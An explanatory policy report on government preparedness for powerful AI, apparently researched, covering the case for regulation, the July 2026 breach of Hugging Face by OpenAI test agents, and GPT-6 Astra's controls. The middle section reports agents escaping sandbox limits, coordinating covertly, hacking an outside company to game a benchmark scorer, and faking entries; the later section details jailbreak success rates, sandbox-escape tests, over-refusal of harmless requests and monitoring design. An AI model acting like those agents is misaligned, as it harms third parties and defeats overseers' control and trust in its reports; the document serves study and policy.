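# Government preparedness for powerful AI: safety regulation, technical controls and how they are enforced

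## What a preparedness regime is and the argument for one

A preparedness regime is the set of laws, institutions and technical controls a government uses to foresee, limit, stop and recover from severe harm caused by AI systems. Governments have long had comparable regimes for nuclear energy, medicines and aviation, but for AI the parts are new and patchy. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and in 2025 California passed its first law on the most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of what companies did to manage the risks was still voluntary at the end of 2025. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations.

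### The systems and the dangers

A general-purpose AI model learns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions. Its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. The weights are worth stealing because anyone who has a copy can run the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually define frontier models by the compute, or computing power, used to train them. Engineers measure compute in operations for a single training run and in chips for a company's total stock. Few companies can afford to develop a leading model. Doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year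 since 2020. Legislators classify companies that train frontier models as large frontier developers if their revenue exceeds a threshold, usually 500 million dollars a year.

Catastrophic risk here means a risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from one event, though each law sets its own figures. Such an event could come from misuse, such as someone using a model's help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It could also come from loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions in a way the developer cannot promptly stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, covered in the next section, was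 a loss of control in the broader sense.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. If that goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Either could make AI progress much faster and leave a government less time to react.

### Six tasks

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early design for a regime. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover. The design had three building blocks: processes for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues), released later in 2023 and published in its final form in *Science*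 in May 2024, added that governments must be ready to halt development. Combining these proposals and extending them to the aftermath of an accident gives a regime six tasks.

A government first needs information. It can require developers to register their models, share test results and report any "critical safety incident", the legal term for an event that developers must report to the government. Protecting whistleblowers helps the government learn what a company would prefer not to disclose. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues went much further, asking for outside auditors to be on site from the start of development, with the right to inspect a model's inner workings and to retrain it to see what it could then do.

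Setting standards means deciding which tests a developer must run and what must follow from the results. Much of the raw material already exists in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish the dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A typical commitment is conditional: if a model can meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the company adds specified security and monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a public version with four grades:

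- A model with no severe risk goes out without extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer keeps watch for a period, perhaps 12 months, in case new techniques make the model more dangerous.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer vets its customers and blocks the dangerous uses.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

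Somebody then has to check compliance. In the weakest form of checking, a company certifies its own conduct. A stronger form is an authority that can demand documents, inspect sites and impose fines. The strongest is a licence. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would resemble American rules for experimental aircraft or for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, where the danger begins well before any product reaches the public. A government can also delegate the checking of a developer's models and safeguards to a licensed outside body, which California calls an independent verification organization. Or it can shift the burden of proof to the developer by demanding a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write safety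 cases.

Technical controls apply to an AI system and to access to it. They include security for the model's weights, limits on who may use which functions, filters on inputs and outputs, and software that monitors the model in use. Each sometimes fails, so developers use several together, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

In an emergency, the government may need to issue a shutdown order, which requires a developer to restrict, slow or stop a model. The order works only while the developer still controls the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights that other people have downloaded. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

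Responding after harm occurs covers restoring services, helping victims, finding the cause and changing the rules. Offline backups help after a cyberattack, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help after an outbreak. This is the least tested part of a regime. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harm from AI.

In the United States, regulation also depends on which government may act, because federal law can displace state law. This is called preemption, and it can happen even when the federal law is less strict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tobacco, where weaker federal rules overrode state efforts to respond to the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill.

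### The case for government action

Many countries already regulate AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this leaves a gap. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Users discovered, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Second, safeguards on a deployed model can fail against a determined user. Third, models spread through open publication, imitation or theft to people whom hospital and bank regulators don't oversee.

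Those reasons support placing the rules on the developer, but they don't show that the developer would neglect the job if left alone. The case for compulsion depends on four more premises, some better supported than others.

One reason for regulation is that the harm falls on third parties. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, and the price of the model does not include their losses. Economists call this an externality. It already occurs on a smaller scale when somebody uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, which harms the person shown. The ordinary remedy is liability, and the case for regulation would be much weaker if courts could reliably make developers pay. But it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the model's developer, the maker of the application, the business that deploys it and the user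 may all share the blame. A court also cannot collect more than a company owns, and the losses from a catastrophe could easily exceed that.

Bommasani and colleagues give an example of what courts achieve on their own. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of those machines within a day. Morris received probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. The premise about third parties therefore seems sound, but it supports compulsory insurance or clearer liability rules about as well as it supports a regulator.

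Developers know more than outsiders about what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, and they often have more capable systems in house than any they sell. Independent researchers can't afford to repeat the work. Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies in other industries have misused this kind of advantage. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues caution that the comparison has limits, because AI companies need not share those motives and many have published their safety frameworks. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach that uses the industry's expertise and has independent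 people check its claims.

A harder problem for this premise is that developers often don't fully understand their own models. They cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and nobody can reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. Compulsory disclosure reveals only what developers believe about their models, which may be incomplete or wrong, so a regime also needs testers, either its own or somebody else's.

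The evidence is thinner for the claim that competition penalises the cautious firm. The mechanism is plausible enough. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes the penalty. What companies have actually done points both ways. In 2025 several developers chose to add safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. On the other hand, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven fulfilment, and they report limited evidence on whether the safety measures that leading developers share work over the long term. (The case for self-regulation comes up again with the White House Accord.)

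Companies also compete across borders, and a national law can't bind foreign rivals in their own countries. Anderljung and colleagues worried that strict rules would drive companies abroad, and suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever its developer is based, because few companies will give up a large market. That should work for products, but it does less about a model that a company builds abroad and keeps for its own use, as a developer might do to run automated AI research.

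The remaining premise is that some harms come too fast, or last too long, for regulation after the event to work. Most safety law grew out of accidents, and that approach fails if the first accident is enormous or irreversible. A leak of model weights, for example, can't be undone. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A major law takes years to draft and negotiate, while the best systems improve from month to month.

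For the gravest harms, the premise rests on forecasts. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI that could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, while granting that opinions on the probability vary. The case for any requirement stronger than disclosure has to depend mostly on this premise. Anderljung and colleagues meant to cover only the development of models that could do harm so serious that remedies afterwards would not be enough.

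### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, which makes it hard for a legislature to decide when to act. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may write needless or wrong rules, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may have no rules when it needs them.

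Governments have made both mistakes. Several decided which models to regulate by the compute used in training, and developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more compute when it answers. Governments made the other mistake with the internet. Its designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. By 1976 researchers were writing about the security of computer systems and had counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 alone, but governments kept responding to individual incidents, and the weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network with many more users. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments have a limited period in which they can easily shape a technology.

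It's not obvious that this history favours acting early on AI. If early choices stick, so do early bad laws, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could ossify. But a legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if some years and products are lost, whereas if it acts too late, nobody can recall a pathogen or a set of published weights. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues go further, arguing that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh" those of preparing too soon. They assert this without calculating it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it in 2023.

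Waiting may not settle the matter either. Bommasani and colleagues describe experts who look at the same partial evidence and disagree about whether large-scale harm is decades or months away. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. One way to ease the dilemma is to start with rules that mainly produce evidence, such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

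### The objection from uncertainty

A sceptic can accept most of this and still think the danger is too uncertain to legislate on. Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it. Developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Almost any restriction looks justified when a guessed probability is multiplied by an unlimited loss.

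The drawbacks of regulation, on the other hand, are familiar and begin at once. Anderljung and colleagues list many drawbacks of their own proposal. Compliance slows innovation, including research on making AI safer. Licensing can concentrate power in the companies that get the licences. Regulators depend on those same companies for expertise and may come to serve them. Officials may keep widening the definition of danger, and a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse the power to block models. On this view, a legislature that regulates on the basis of forecasts accepts definite losses for a benefit that may never come.

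One answer is that forecasts can be good evidence. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. But AI forecasts are less reliable than this analogy suggests, because there is no settled science, comparable to the physics of a bomb, for predicting how models that don't yet exist will behave.

A more convincing approach is to consider what each measure would cost if the danger turned out to be small. Suppose, using invented figures, that an event costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a reporting duty that cuts the chance by a twentieth is worth $50 million a year. If the true chance is a hundred times lower, the duty is still worth $500,000 a year. A halt to all frontier development, even if it removed the risk completely, would be worth $1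 billion a year at the higher chance and $10 million at the lower one, and would probably cost far more than either. People whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold can therefore agree on some cheap measures, though they will not agree on expensive ones.

Several real measures look cheap in this sense. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and published test results would fall mainly on a few large companies, and would supply the evidence that the sceptic finds missing. Better security for critical infrastructure and screening of synthetic DNA orders protect against human attackers whether or not AI helps them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add two designs that demand more of developers as the danger grows. The first is a set of requirements that take effect automatically when models reach a set level of capability, and relax if progress slows. The second is a safety case,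 in which a developer has to show that its system is safe, which is easier when the system can't do very much.

This reply does not justify licensing, limits on research or a long halt. Those measures impose a heavy burden if the danger is small, so the case for them needs the premise about irreversible harm and some evidence that the harm is near. A reserve power to order a halt falls in between. It is much less burdensome than a halt, which is why Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want governments to build the capacity now, but the worry about abuse applies even while the power is unused. Automatic triggers also have a practical weakness. They need a test that detects when a model has reached the set level, and current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose large safety margins to deal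 with this, but those bring back some of the burden that a trigger is meant to avoid.

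## The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face: how a loss of control was found and reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that they had. The known damage was small, but the episode offers a rare chance to see how a loss of control is discovered, because the records are unusually good.

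Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside view by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

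### From the first warning to disclosure

The first signs came two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. In many of these runs OpenAI had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out, but the managers who handled the outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. Security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests.

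The test that led to the breach was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is told of a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, so it had left out many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

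By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers, collected more credentials and obtained some private data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

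Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was.

OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July its investigators linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the company and announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI investigated, found the link and disclosed it.

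### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some coordinated others' work, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information.

The two accounts differ a little on the agents' motive, meaning the reasons they wrote down in their reasoning text. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden string for any task, but they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They searched Hugging Face for records that might show them how to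 fake having used it.

OpenAI's account includes the same reasoning and adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents had broken into another company to get round.

One view is that the agents only did what the test asked, and that the fault lies with the people who designed the training and the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the system "was just completing the task" and quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI had set the agents to hack, and had given many of them tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Earlier training had also rewarded some elaborate forms of cheating.

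But the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents' reasoning shows that many had noticed this limit. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical", which is hard to explain if the task required the attack.

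Neither side in this argument thinks the agents were malicious. Their intent may not matter much to a government, since Hugging Face had to rebuild the same servers either way. The innocent explanation may be more worrying, because plenty of ordinary work involves a hard task and pressure to finish it.

There is better evidence that the conditions of the test mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often the model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also calculated that its existing monitoring of models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both figures are the company's own. They suggest that in this case the model was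 more dangerous in testing than it would have been in customers' hands. Rules that apply only after a model is released would not have covered the breach. To do so, they would have to cover training and testing, and any model a developer runs, whether or not it plans to sell it.

### Other breaches and how long they stayed hidden

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held health statistics, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The Australian government received a report of the intrusion 84 days later, on 10 September. By then, OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity and notifying the organisations affected.

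Other developers' models were involved in similar breaches. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) traced the faulty tests back to April, so the oldest case may have taken more than three months to become public. Meta announced a breach on 6 August. According to an Associated Press item carried by SHOOTonline, Meta said a "misconfiguration" in a test by Irregular, a company it had hired, let a model reach the internet and hack another business. Google models have also breached outside systems during tests.

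Anthropic and Meta made these announcements themselves, but developers have not always been the first to know. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes companies disclosing escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Hugging Face had the staff and software to spot an attack within days, but a small business or public agency might never notice one.

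No AI safety law in force in California required any of these disclosures. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Anthropic and Meta cases also fell outside the law. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027.

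The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which comes closer to describing what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they studied had faked some entries. In every case they saw, though, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. A legislature should decide in advance whether that counts as deceiving the developer, rather than leave the question to an emergency office after the event.

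Lowering the threshold is an obvious fix, but a tighter deadline would have done little in July. OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, well within the 15 days. The discovery itself came late, as agents had been getting round their restrictions since May. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't push developers to look for problems, and it may even favour those that prefer not to.

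Two other changes would have done more. One is a duty to report near misses, such as the internet access in late May, before anyone outside the company is hurt. Regulators would then have to sort through many more reports, most of them trivial. The other is a duty to monitor models, since even a shutdown order depends on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI now supports such a duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company asking the state to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could break through a third party's security.

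### Who investigates

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access at all. It gave Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work with the reasoning intact, let them question its researchers, and twice invited them back when the early data proved incomplete.

OpenAI still set the terms of the investigation. The investigators spent six days on site and examined seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders had got, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without noting it. The investigators also could not run the research model that had led the attack.

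They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. Those copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have caught any.

METR had asked for more than this. After the breach but before the August report, it called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, these would cover questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A developer with no legal duty to cooperate can refuse an inquiry, or agree to one but exclude awkward questions. Air-crash investigators do not need the airline's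 consent, and the case for giving AI investigators similar powers is strong. Such powers would also protect a developer that had behaved well, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a favourable finding.

### The California suit

California had no rule that fitted, so it turned to its general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, the first suit by a state over the attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out his two claims. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

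Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta calls the breach "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and OpenAI's own timeline of missed signs since May supports his claim. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office more than 80 losses of control during testing but made only 27 public. Most of these incidents may have harmed nobody. One occurred on 20 September, after staff had supposedly tightened the controls. By Bonta's account, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

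OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

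### Could liability do the work of regulation?

A critic of new AI laws could point to this suit as proof that existing laws are enough. Those laws apply to any company and any technology, and nobody had to define a frontier model or forecast a danger to use them. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks a judge might order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce the fullest account yet of what happened.

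The breach is also close to an ideal case for liability. Harm is often hard to trace to its source, but here OpenAI has published the chain of events, and it has enough money to pay for the damage. If courts struggle to assign liability in this case, they are unlikely to manage it in harder ones.

Anyone trying to hold OpenAI liable in court may well struggle. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and his company, the obvious plaintiff, indicated that it would not sue. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed its own suit in late September, though it does not claim to have been hacked. The suit relies on a California law against *intentionally* entering computers without authorisation, according to California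 Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). A court will have to decide what counts as intent when software breaks in without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

The money at stake is also a weak deterrent. If a judge found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits that the METR and Redwood investigators used in six days. A judge could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Surrendered profits might add to it, but it is hard to say what profit OpenAI made from testing a model it never sold. Compensation for Hugging Face would be limited to the harm that actually occurred, which was modest, and would not reflect the harm people fear similar agents might do at a hospital or a power company.

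Bonta did not file until four months after the attack, and a settlement would end the search for evidence before trial. A court order would impose rules designed by a judge on OpenAI alone, while Anthropic, Meta and Google continued under whatever rules they had set for themselves.

The suit can still be useful, because penalties and court orders give companies a reason to take safety rules seriously. Clear rules would make suits like this one easier to decide. If a statute had required OpenAI to monitor its tests, the court could decide whether it had done so instead of what it should have foreseen. Rules made in advance would also help with disclosure. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own reports and admissions, and other developers will have noticed that. When disclosure is voluntary and exposes a company to liability, its lawyers have good reason to advise against disclosing.

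## GPT-6 Astra: the technical controls on a model its developer rated Critical

Seventeen days after OpenAI announced its part in the July breach, it warned that a new model might be capable of much more serious cyberattacks than the models involved. That model, GPT-6 Astra, became the first that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest danger rating. OpenAI has published a great deal about how it controls Astra, including several unfavorable results, so the model is a good case for studying what technical controls can do and how much of that a government could check.

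### From test results to a danger level

OpenAI rates its models under the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

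Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model is High if it makes an existing threat significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI has to put safeguards on a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

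The path from score to rating is clearest in biology, where OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for each test. One test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and its threshold of 31 per cent is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 56 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report issued with the model. It reached the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, one of them only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that the model may know the answer. It reached none of the four thresholds for Critical, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology.

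A score above the threshold is only one input to the rating. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff appointed by OpenAI's leadership, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the panel. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### From warning to release in four weeks

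OpenAI issued the public warning on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It tightened security and paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

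On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of writing exploits for software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

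OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

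The rating was still a matter of judgement. Irregular, the security company whose test of a Meta model had gone wrong that summer, also examined Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious reading.

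It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its framework's rule that it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and it had paused some work on Astra while the rest continued under tighter controls. OpenAI can argue that Astra was not rated Critical until September, and that it had specified the controls by then. Because OpenAI writes the standard and decides when a model has met it, an outsider would struggle to prove a violation.

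OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with verified defenders to follow.

### Refusals, classifiers and identity checks

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse forbidden requests, even when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attack software had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models.

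About one attack in twelve (8.5 per cent) still worked, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and few users write prompts as effective as these, but the calculation shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI backs up Astra's refusals with classifiers, separate models that check conversations as they happen. A fast classifier flags anything to do with biology or hacking. A slower one then checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and blocks it if so. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds a detector that monitors patterns of activity inside Astra and can hold back an answer until the slower check finishes.

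OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks, one part of which took an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time. The search found new ways to get the model's help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has addressed them. Four outside companies also searched and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still expects there will always be some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Classifiers also have trouble with an attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking steps and spreads them over several accounts.

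Stricter screening also affects honest users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

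Defenders suffer most from this, because they need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI gives verified defenders more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply, and individuals can join after proving their identity and turning on stronger account security. Security teams often ask for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration they use to judge whether a flaw is serious. Astra completes 2.4 per cent of such requests with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

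OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the most dangerous requests, because an identity check can't show what a customer will do and a thief can take over a trusted account. Identity checks are also irrelevant when the model acts on its own, as it did in July.

### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI has rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests models. It runs model-written code in stronger sandboxes, or closed-off spaces on a computer, and has separated risky work from the internet so that a single breach should not be enough for a model to get out. It has also removed vulnerable shared services of the kind an agent exploited in May.

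Astra is good at attacking barriers of this kind. OpenAI tested it on 22 pieces of software resembling the first layer of its own defences, and Astra broke through 10 of them, while Sol broke through one. The result doesn't mean that Astra could escape, because there are further layers behind that software, but sandboxes built for one generation of models may not contain the next. Isolation is also much weaker after release, because customers connect the model to their own email, files and code.

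Monitoring is supposed to catch whatever gets past the other controls. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest, and it now monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it writes a token, which is a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

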